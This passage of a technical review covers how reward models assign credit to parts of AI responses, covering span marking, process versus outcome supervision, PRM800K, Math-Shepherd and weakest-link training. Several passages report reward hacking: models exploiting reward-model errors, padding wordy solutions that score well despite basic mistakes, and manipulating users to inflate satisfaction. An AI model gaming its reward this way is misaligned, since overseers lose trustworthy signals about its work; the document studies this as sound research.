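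The comparisons in CH-Wang and colleagues' dataset are less informative about raters than this example, because no rater compared an edited version with the one before it. The researchers assumed that each edit was an improvement because it addressed a complaint. They acknowledge that they can't tell how large each improvement is, or even whether every edit is an improvement, since a half-edited response may be inconsistent in style or purpose.

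Comparisons can still be more useful for training when the responses differ only slightly. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo revise a smaller model's answers while keeping most of the text, and used the revisions as the preferred answers. For another dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch. With the same training method, training on the revisions raised the smaller model's best score on a set of hard questions by 7.65 points, while training on the fresh answers lowered it by 1.70. The source of the preferred answers can't explain the gap, because it was the same in both datasets. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that pairs with fewer irrelevant differences make credit assignment easier.

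Very similar pairs also have a disadvantage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, rewards a larger gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) explains that this gap can grow even while the preferred response becomes less likely, and that the probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on their single edits could make the model's output degenerate, so they used a different training method for those pairs.

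### Edits with side effects

When language models make the edits, they often change more than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this in code, where the smallest correct edit can be known exactly. They inserted one or two small bugs into 400 working programs and asked models to repair them. One bug needed only a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its program passed the same tests as the one-line fix. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess change by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale where 1 means replacing everything.

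Marking spans of text can help limit what a rewrite changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that added or removed particular behaviours in 50 pairs of responses. When the model received quotations showing where the behaviour occurred, an AI judge's average score for how successful and minimal the removals were rose from 7.97 to 9.32 out of 10. The score for additions rose less, from 9.38 to 9.60. The researchers also excluded unsuitable behaviours from the guided version, so the quotations may not account for all of the improvement.

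Even a short edit can change two things. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the model had to add a request for clarification to a poor answer about waves. It replaced an irrelevant question about water on the moon with one about which kind of wave the user meant. The reward model's score rose by 2.5 points, but part of the increase could come from removing the irrelevant question. Reber and colleagues' double rewrites cancel only the side effects that are the same in both directions.

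People's own edits may be more restrained, but *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that a user may improve a response only partly. The edited version can then still contain faults, and a model trained to copy it would learn them.

### Faults that have no location

A rater can't highlight words that are missing. In Wu and colleagues' data, workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete. They marked the missing information in the source passages instead, and the researchers gave each whole answer a single reward for completeness. In machine translation, *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) provides a special tag for omissions, while annotators for *SiniticMTError* (2025) write the missing words into the translation and then highlight them. All three methods rely on a source text that shows what is missing, which a request for advice usually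 doesn't have.

AI reviewers also have difficulty noticing omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models lists of acceptable answers with planted mistakes. Without a list of candidate answers to consult, the models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong additions but only 10% to 15% of the omissions. Giving a stronger reviewer such a list changed the size of the gap, but omissions remained harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, summarises the proposed explanation that a reviewer can question only the items it can name, so confirming that nothing is missing requires listing everything that should be there.

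A model trained only on marked errors can avoid penalties by writing less. For example, "Your figure is too low" contains no errors but doesn't help the user find the right figure. Wu and colleagues' model moved in this direction when they removed the completeness reward.

Other faults are hard to mark with a single span. A rater who objects to the tone may have to highlight the entire reply, which locates the problem no better than a low score for tone would. When two sentences contradict each other, either would be acceptable alone. A word such as "goblin" may be a fault only when it is overused across thousands of responses.

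Adding up marks is also an unreliable way to judge a whole text. A common formula for translations subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error, so a text twice as long with the same rate of errors loses twice as many points. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Ranking 13 sets of translations by overall score agreed better with specialists' earlier evaluation than ranking them by totals calculated from the marks. CH-Wang and colleagues also had annotators answer questions about each response as a whole after marking its spans.

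### Faults that raters do not mark

Even careful raters miss errors that can be marked in a specific span of text. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review errors they had marked earlier. The translators deleted only about a tenth of their marks but added 30% more for Chinese-to-English translations and 41% more for English-to-German. Judged by their revised marks, they had found about 75% and 69% of the errors, respectively, the first time.

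Missed errors matter because training treats unmarked text as good. Wu and colleagues' reward models learned to give +1 to sentences with no marked factual errors. If raters reliably mark clumsy repetition but overlook false dates, the model learns to avoid repetition and may earn rewards for false dates. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed most factual errors in assertive responses, and a highlighting tool would not have helped them notice them.

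When several of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked the same responses, they showed almost no agreement on exact spans. The researchers point out that they hadn't asked annotators to mark every fault, so an annotator might well accept another's mark after seeing it. For the same reason, an unmarked span is weak evidence that the annotator approved of it. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per response and only 0.5 liked ones, so the data contain little direct evidence about what they valued.

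Marks can also cover too much. A rater might highlight "because each sale contributes $10" when only the number is wrong. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) therefore penalises the span as a unit and lets the model learn which words to make less likely. Labelling tokens separately isn't necessarily better. In *Text2Grad* (2025), token-by-token labelling labelled about 70% of tokens, many of them function words, which made training less stable and annotation six to eight times as expensive.

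A second review finds more errors, but earlier marks can mislead the reviewer. Riley and colleagues added false error marks at random places where no annotator had found an error. Reviewers left 13% of these false marks unchanged in the Chinese–English translations and 25% in the English–German ones.

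## Process supervision: labels on each reasoning step

When a model writes out its reasoning in steps, raters can label each step instead of marking spans. Process supervision gives training feedback on every step, whereas outcome supervision gives it only on the final result. To see why this matters, suppose a model answers the question about the business plan as follows:

1. Each sale contributes $25 − $10 = $20.
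2. The business must sell $60,000 / $20 = 4,000 units to break even.

Both steps are wrong. The contribution is $15, and 60,000 divided by 20 is 3,000. But the mistakes cancel out, so the final figure of 4,000 is correct. A program that checks only the final answer gives this solution full marks, so training makes both mistakes more likely. If the model later repeats only the bad subtraction, its answer will be 3,000 sales, which would leave the business $15,000 short.

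### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For outcome supervision, the researchers had a DeepMind language model write its own solutions, then retrained it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained the same model to imitate complete solutions written by people. They then sampled 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one, either by majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model trained on final answers.

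| | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer, majority vote | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Wrong final answer, reward model | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, majority vote | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, reward model | 12.4% | 4.4% |

Outcome supervision produced nearly as many correct answers from far less human input, since people had to supply only a number for each question. But its correct answers more often came from faulty reasoning. In one example, the model correctly calculated that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

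The rates of faulty reasoning are imprecise because people checked 200 correctly answered problems for each model and often disagreed. The majority-vote figures are 7.9% for outcome supervision and 4.8% for process supervision if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. Outcome supervision does worse by either standard, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

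The researchers also trained a reward model on people's labels of where the first major mistake occurred in 1,560 solutions. Choosing solutions with this model reduced faulty reasoning only slightly further, to 3.5%. One reason may be that the reward model trained on final answers had already learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other areas, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, for example when manipulating users makes them report more satisfaction.

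### The 800,000 labels of PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and many more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The labellers knew each problem's final answer but did not see a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

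"Let's Verify Step by Step" labelled each solution only up to its first error. The step labels add nothing to a verdict on the whole solution if it is entirely correct, and add only the location of the first mistake if it isn't. Labelling the later steps too would have given process supervision a larger advantage and made it more expensive.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25.

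*Let's Verify Step by Step* tested its step-trained reward model by having it score 1,860 GPT-4 solutions to each of 500 problems. The highest-scoring solution had the correct final answer for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained only on final answers did slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

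All these percentages count correct final answers, so they don't measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train GPT-4 to score well on the reward models, which could have taught it to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

### The same solutions with different labels

The two reward models learned from different solutions as well as different labels. The outcome-trained model learned from a random sample about ten times larger than PRM800K, the step-trained model's dataset. PRM800K consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier step-trained model had rated highly, because the researchers wanted labels on mistakes it had failed to detect. The step-trained model's better result could therefore have come from the choice of solutions.

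To remove this confound, they trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels. Paying people to label everything again would have cost too much, so the large step-trained model supplied the labels. The table shows how each method would label the two-step solution about the business plan, provided the large model detected the subtraction error.

| Source of the labels | Label for the solution |
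|---|---|
| Large model judges each step | Step 1 is wrong |
| Large model judges the whole solution | Wrong |
| Program checks the final answer | Correct |

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large model's ratings of whole solutions were also noticeably more useful than the final-answer check. These two outcome baselines differ because the final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck, so the gap between them shows how much harm those wrong approvals do. Comparing step labels with whole-solution ratings from the same model shows the benefit of locating the error.

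Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's labels the more relevant baseline, because they think faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer more often on the problems they used than it usually does. They also suggest why Uesato's team found such similar final-answer errors with process and outcome supervision. In Lightman and colleagues' results, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage of process supervision appeared as the number of labelled solutions grew.

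### What a step label measures

PRM800K has three labels. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. The labels record a little about usefulness as well as validity. Early in the project, labellers could get stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made "frustratingly slow progress". But the researchers counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions, because this worked slightly better than counting them as negative (78.2% against 77.4%). The score therefore measures whether each step is valid, so a true but pointless remark, such as "60,000 is an even number", would not lower it.

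Step labels also don't measure how much a rater likes the response. Someone may find a valid derivation tedious and prefer the reply without it, and someone who only wants the break-even figure may be happy with the solution whose errors cancel. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the whole solution a low score if any one step is likely to be invalid. This suits a proof but may not match what a particular user cares about.

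### Why many reasoning models learn from final answers

These experiments are now several years old, and many developers have since taken the cheaper approach of rewarding only the final answer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, note that most work on training with automatically checked answers does this. The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the models received a reward of 1 for a correct solution to a mathematics or coding problem and 0 otherwise.

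*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this worked for R1-Zero, an experimental version. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a training signal of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Every token in an answer receives the same signal, including any that are part of a mistake. R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition nevertheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to go back and check its work.

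DeepSeek had tried step reward models and reported three problems. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the developers concluded that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model finds ways to score well without doing the task better. They still considered step reward models good at choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman's team had used theirs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that step rewards might have stopped R1 from learning to correct itself, but offers this as an explanation, not an experimental result.

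Rewarding only answers left other parts of the reasoning uncontrolled. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. Ordinary requests have no answer to check, so DeepSeek used reward models for those. Its helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. DeepSeek limited this preference-based training to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more of it could lead to reward hacking.

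### Fluent but wrong steps

A wrong step can look plausible, as in one of the errors that Lightman's step-trained model missed. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, and got 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

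In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that such mistakes are common. A leading step reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, approved 95% of the correct steps in one benchmark but also 69% of the wrong ones. They partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are. A model trained on each label separately can do well by approving most steps, especially fluent ones.

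Approving wrong work does more lasting damage than rejecting correct work. Suppose 20 of every 100 solutions are correct, and a reward model approves all of those and half of the wrong ones. Of the 60 approved solutions, 40 are wrong, so one picked at random is correct only a third of the time, and generating more doesn't help. If the reward model instead rejected every wrong solution and half of the correct ones, every solution it approved would be correct, and the developer could make up for the rejected ones by generating more.

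The proposed remedy is PRISM, a training method unrelated to the PRISM dataset of users' ratings. It trains the reward model on pairs of next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same beginning. To create more wrong steps without new human labels, the researchers take a later step from the same solution and present it too early. The share of wrong steps approved fell from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4% to 13%. The method also changes what the score measures, because a step presented too early may still be true, and the reward model therefore learns to penalise steps that are out of order as well as steps that are false.

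The consequences are more serious when a model trains on step scores. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (*VeriGate*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the product of its step scores alone. It solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1% after training on final answers. Using PRISM's reward model raised this to 42.5%, still far below the result for final answers. But a seven-billion-parameter model scored about 92% with either reward, so step rewards don't always cause a collapse.

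*VeriGate* also checked whether the step-trained model's reasoning had improved, using a second reward model, Math-Shepherd, which had learned its step scores without human labels. The reasoning scored an average of 0.51 from the reward model used in training but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. In one example, the trained model wrote a neatly numbered, wordy solution to a geometry problem that scored highly despite a basic error.

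### Step boundaries and corrected steps

Lightman and colleagues avoided disputes about step boundaries by training their model to write each step on a new line. The line breaks are still somewhat arbitrary, and they affect the total score because the step scores are multiplied. Ten lines at 0.98 each give 0.82, but the same reasoning spread over 20 lines at 0.98 gives 0.67. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead defines the process reward as a sum of step scores, which favors more steps. Splitting one valid step into two can then double its reward, and so can adding a true but pointless remark.

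Mistakes that the model later corrects cause a different problem. Suppose a model writes that each sale contributes $20, corrects this to $25 − $10 = $15, and then correctly divides $60,000 by $15. In Uesato's data, every step from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect, so the correction and the division would get the same label as the mistake. In PRM800K, labelling would stop at the mistake, so the correction would have no label. If a reward model gives the mistaken step a probability of 0.05, the product of the step probabilities for the whole solution can't exceed 0.05, even if every later step is correct.

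These labelling rules suit models like R1 less well than they suited the models of 2022 and 2023, because these newer models learned to correct themselves during training. A final-answer reward gives full credit both to a solution whose errors the model corrected and to one whose errors happened to cancel.

### Combining step and outcome rewards

One compromise is to add the two rewards together, but the weights can change which solution scores higher. A perfect checker would approve none of the steps in the lucky solution, whose errors cancel, and half of the steps in one that gets the $15 right and then divides wrongly. If steps and the final answer count equally, the lucky solution scores 0.5 and the other 0.25. If steps make up 90% of the reward, the lucky solution scores 0.1 and the other 0.45.

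Palandye and colleagues tested several weights on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. A program compared the model's intermediate calculations with those in GSM8K's reference solutions, so there was no learned step model to exploit. GPT-4o helped classify the errors in the resulting solutions.

| Share of the reward based on steps | Correct final answers | Solutions with valid reasoning, out of 45 |
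|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% | 61.1% | 27 |
| 50% | 57.4% | – |
| 10% | 49.3% | – |
| 0% | 53.8% | 18 |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning, although the researchers describe its reasoning as more valid in their summary. The model tended to write long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Each calculation could match the reference even if the whole solution was incoherent. A small reward for the final answer coincided with much better reasoning, but 45 problems is a small sample, and the researchers report a single accuracy figure for each mixture. The poor result when 10% of the reward was for steps could partly reflect chance differences in training.

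*VeriGate* uses step scores only when a model's attempts at a problem all receive the same reward, so final answers provide nothing to learn from. For example, if a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 of its attempts will fail 44% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 15.1% to 27.7%, but on GSM8K only from 71.1% to 72.1%. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it relies entirely on final answers, so it would still reward solutions whose errors cancel out.

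*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Posterior GRPO, a method for code that does roughly the reverse. It adds a reward for good reasoning only if the final program is correct, so better reasoning raises the score of a correct program but not of a wrong one.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, kept both rewards on throughout training but replaced the learned step model with exact checks. They first taught models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format, stating, for example, each candidate move's chance of winning. A program could then extract these claims and compare them with Stockfish's output. Stockfish is a strong chess engine. They gave more weight to the kinds of claims that the model got wrong most often. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

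| | Format training only | Then rewards for the final move | Then rewards for the move and the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in stated winning chances | 31 points | 45 points | 22 points |
| Chose the move it had rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

Training on the final move alone made the model much better at choosing moves but worse at explaining them. In more than a quarter of positions, it recommended a move that its own analysis had not rated highest. Checking the claims in the analysis as well fixed the analysis without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where a program can check the arithmetic. The method needs a reliable check for each kind of claim. Stockfish can estimate a player's winning chances, but no comparable program can check the business plan's assumption that customers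 will pay $25.

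## Inferring credit for parts from a single overall score

Labelling every step requires people's time or a program that can check each claim, while judging the whole response often takes little effort. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the credit for each part from the overall verdict alone, which requires them to assume some rule for how the parts combine to produce that verdict.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three rules for assigning credit to the parts of a response. Under additive credit, a response's score is the sum of its parts' scores. Under continuation-based credit, a step's value is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Under weakest-link credit, a solution is correct only if every step is correct.

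### One mistake under three rules

Suppose a model answers the question about the business plan in four steps and gets the division wrong:

1. The business must cover $60,000 of fixed costs.
2. Each sale contributes $25 − $10 = $15.
3. $60,000 / $15 = 3,000.
4. The business must sell 3,000 units to break even.

The right answer is 4,000, so a program marks the solution wrong. The table shows how each rule would spread the blame if a wrong solution scores −1. To produce the continuations, another model tries eight times to finish the solution from each point. The results of these attempts are hypothetical.

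| Step | Additive: equal share of the score | Continuations that reach 4,000 | Weakest link: does the solution so far contain an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 6 of 8 | No |
| 2 | −0.25 | 7 of 8 | No |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1 of 8 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0 of 8 | Yes |

Splitting the overall score equally among the steps penalizes the sound steps as much as the mistake. Training on many solutions can correct some of this, because steps 1 and 2 also occur in correct solutions, where they receive higher scores. But step 4 only repeats the figure from step 3. If the bad division in step 3 and the bad conclusion in step 4 always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their scores.

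The continuations point to step 3, where the chance of success falls from seven in eight to one in eight. (One continuation corrected the bad division.) The weakest-link rule also points to step 3, where the error first appears. Step 4 isn't judged separately under this rule, because the solution still contains that error.

### Sentence scores learned from whole preferences

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) applies the additive rule to ordinary preference data. A segmentation model divides each response into sentences, and the reward model scores the text as it stands after each one. A sentence's score is the change it makes:

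score of sentence i = r(prompt and first i sentences) − r(prompt and first i − 1 sentences)

The method takes a weighted sum of these scores, with one weight per sentence, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit the total to choices between whole responses.

With equal weights, this method reduces to an ordinary reward model for whole responses. For three sentences, the sum is (r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂) = r₃ − r₀. The intermediate scores cancel, and r₀ depends only on the prompt.

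The running scores that cancel could take almost any value. Suppose the correct, flattering reply about the business plan has a total of 1.1. If the running score is 0.9 after "This is a superb plan", the praise gets 0.9 and the corrected figure gets 0.2. If the running score is 0.2 instead, the praise gets 0.2 and the figure gets 0.9. Both versions make the same predictions about complete replies, but they imply different things about what the rater liked. Only ratings of replies that stop after the praise would help to tell the two versions apart.

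The paper avoids the collapse by learning unequal weights. A sentence is meant to count for more if the text up to that point is closer in meaning to the complete response. But raters' choices still constrain only the weighted total. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the method was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a response-level model. It also did better than the alternatives for training an assistant. Both results are based on whole responses, so they don't show that the sentence scores match what raters thought of each sentence.

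Some methods score individual tokens. In one called ImplicitPRM, a token's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The token scores add up to the solution's score, and training fits that total to whether the final answer was correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues object that every step in a solution then receives the same training signal, whichever step was at fault.

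### Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model to score the steps of a solution without human labels. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a "completer" model finishes the solution eight times from that step, and a program checks the final answers. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

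In the four-step example, the hard labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The bad division counts as a good step because one continuation repaired it, and step 4 gets the blame instead.

More continuations make this kind of mistake more likely. If the completer recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, at least one of four continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. But using fewer continuations would mean missing more sound steps. If the completer succeeds only 20% of the time after a sound step on a hard problem, four continuations will all fail 41% of the time, and eight 17% of the time.

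Wang and colleagues checked the automatic labels against 160 steps they labelled by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. As they added more continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, which they attributed to false positives, while the soft labels got closer to the human ones. Reward models trained on either kind worked about equally well, so the team used hard labels, which were simpler to train on.

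The labels were good enough to train a useful reward model. When a Llama model wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, the Math-Shepherd reward model picked a correct solution for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 39.4% for a majority vote. Training a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on the step scores raised its accuracy on such problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training it with a reward model based on final answers raised its accuracy to 31.3%.

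However, the labels depend on the completer as well as the step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that a sound step looks wrong if the completer can't finish the problem, and a wrong step looks sound if the completer later corrects it. The second error is more common with models that check their own work, as many now do. The method also takes a lot of computation. Running eight continuations from each of nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 chips.

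*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search to reduce the number of tests. It tests the middle of a solution first, then searches the half that must contain the first error, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16. The search treats a partial solution as sound if any continuation succeeds. In the four-step example, continuations would succeed after steps 2 and 3, so the search would wrongly place the mistake in step 4.

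### Success chances as rewards

A step's chance of success can also be a poor reward for training, even when it is estimated perfectly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a model trained to maximise the sum of these chances may learn the wrong strategy.

For example, suppose a problem has an easy method that works 60% of the time whatever the model does next, and a hard method that always works if the next step is right. The completer gets that step right only 10% of the time. Over two steps, the easy method's rewards total 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while the hard method's total 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, even when the model gets the next step right. Training on these rewards therefore favours the easy method, although a model that learned the hard one would always succeed.

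The remedy is to reward the change in the chance of success, known as the advantage. If the completer starts by choosing each method half the time, its initial chance of success is 0.35. The rewards then total 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 for the easy method and −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 for the hard one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, for any completer, the best strategy under exact advantages is also the best for the original task.

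This works because the changes add up to the final result minus the initial chance, and the initial chance is the same for every solution. In the four-step example, an initial chance of five in eight gives changes of +1/8, +1/8, −6/8 and −1/8. They total −5/8, with most of the loss at the bad division. Continuations can therefore provide additive credit that locates the mistake, which equal shares could not do, but they require new evidence from each point in the solution.

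### Solutions as bags of prefixes

The weakest-link method needs no continuations. Jia, Fang and colleagues adapt multiple instance learning, a technique for data in which each label covers a whole group of items. For example, a medical slide may be labelled abnormal even if only one small region is abnormal. The slide is a "bag" of regions, and the bag is positive if at least one region is.

Here, each solution is a bag of prefixes, meaning the solution up to step 1, up to step 2 and so on. A prefix is positive if it contains an error. The reward model gives each prefix a probability of error, and a formula combines these into one probability of error for the whole solution. Training compares only this combined probability with the verdict on the final answer.

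Using the maximum, the obvious formula since a solution is as bad as its worst prefix, soon made the reward model useless for locating errors. Its predictions stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. The last prefix is the complete solution, so the model could fit every label by scoring that prefix alone.

They replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

probability for the solution = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each weight wₜ is proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

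Prefixes that seem more likely to contain an error get more weight. The setting α controls how much more. The formula approaches the maximum as α approaches zero and a plain average as α grows. The table shows the combined probability for three sets of predictions about the four-step solution.

| Predictions for the four prefixes | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
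| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the last is judged wrong) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (true labels) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (all judged wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The solution is wrong, so training pushes the combined probability towards 1. All three rows satisfy the maximum equally well. With α = 1, judging only the last prefix to be wrong fits badly, which discourages the collapse. But judging every prefix to be wrong fits even better than the truth does, so something else has to keep the sound steps from being judged wrong.

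### Why sound steps must also appear in correct solutions

That protection comes from correct solutions, in which every prefix should have a low probability of error. If "The business must cover $60,000 of fixed costs" also opens many correct solutions, a model that labels it an error would be wrong about all of them.

Jia, Fang and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. There must be a fixed number M such that, for any set of sound prefixes, the probability of finding one in a wrong solution is at most M times the probability of finding one in a correct solution. This is a form of overlap, which is needed because we can separate a sound beginning from the mistakes that may follow it only if the data also contain that beginning without the mistakes.

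The condition amounts to a minimum success rate after any sound prefix. With M = 9, the model must have at least a 10% chance of finishing from there without an error. Suppose one valid method is so laborious that the model always makes a mistake before the end. The method's first steps then appear only in wrong solutions, and a reward model that scores them as errors will fit the labels at least as well as one that does not. Sampling continuations would also make these steps look wrong, since none of the continuations would succeed.

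If the condition holds and α is small enough, only the true labels minimise the average loss over unlimited data, though training on real data may not find them. A very small α also concentrates training on one prefix at a time, so the researchers had to look for a compromise. They used α = 1 in their main experiments, but 0.2 and 0.03 worked best on two other datasets.

The proof also assumes that a solution is labeled positive exactly when it contains an error. This assumption fails when a program checks only the final answer and a solution's errors cancel out. It also fails when a solution corrects its own mistakes. For these solutions, the researchers suggest judging only the reasoning that remains after the model withdraws the faulty part. They describe how this could work but do not test it.

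### Inferred credit against step labels

The ProcessBench benchmark allows a direct test because people marked the first error, if any, in each solution. Its score combines the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model correctly locates the first error with the percentage of sound solutions it accepts. Jia, Fang and colleagues used several methods to train reward models on final answers, without human step labels. The table gives the average score over four sets of problems.

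| Method | Source of credit | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | Sum of token scores | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| OmegaPRM | Continuations with a search | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| PQM | Continuations, used to rank steps | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Weakest link | Weighted average over prefixes | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The weakest-link method did best on average, but it still missed most errors in difficult work. The Qwen version found the first error in 51% of flawed solutions to school problems, but in only 11% of those to the hardest set of competition problems. On that set, ImplicitPRM and PQM scored higher. The comparison also used some human step labels, because the researchers used one of the four sets to choose α and to tune cut-offs for several rival methods.

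A more controlled experiment used 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human step labels. One reward model learned from the label on each step. Another learned only from whether each solution contained an error, so it had to infer credit for each step. This second model scored 64.3, close to the first. On a dataset covering 14 subjects, including law and health, the second model scored 46.0 and the first scored 49.5.

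This is good evidence that step labels add little once the verdict on each solution is accurate. But these verdicts came from the step labels, so no solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning was marked correct. When the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and still labelled them correct, the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Collecting accurate verdicts may be harder than training on them, since somebody has to read each solution closely enough to know it contains no error.

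Continuation labels compare less well with human labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained reward models on continuation labels, on an AI judge's labels and on the human labels in PRM800K. On ProcessBench, the human labels gave the best results with the least data, and the continuation labels gave the worst results with the most. When the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, the continuation labels came first and the human labels last. This reversal is understandable, because that task counts correct final answers and continuation labels measure the chance of reaching one. But a developer who sees good results from picking solutions could wrongly conclude that the step scores are accurate.

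### When totals are enough to train a model

In theory, totals can be almost as useful as step rewards for training. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie consider a learner that has a fixed set of past attempts and knows only the total reward for each. They assume that the total is a sum of step rewards, and choose the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals. They then bound how far these estimates can misjudge a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do at each step. With probability at least 1 − δ,

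error in the policy's average total ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, and K is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures how well the data cover the steps the policy would take. C is 2 if the policy takes some step in some situation twice as often as that step appears there in the data, and no step is covered worse.

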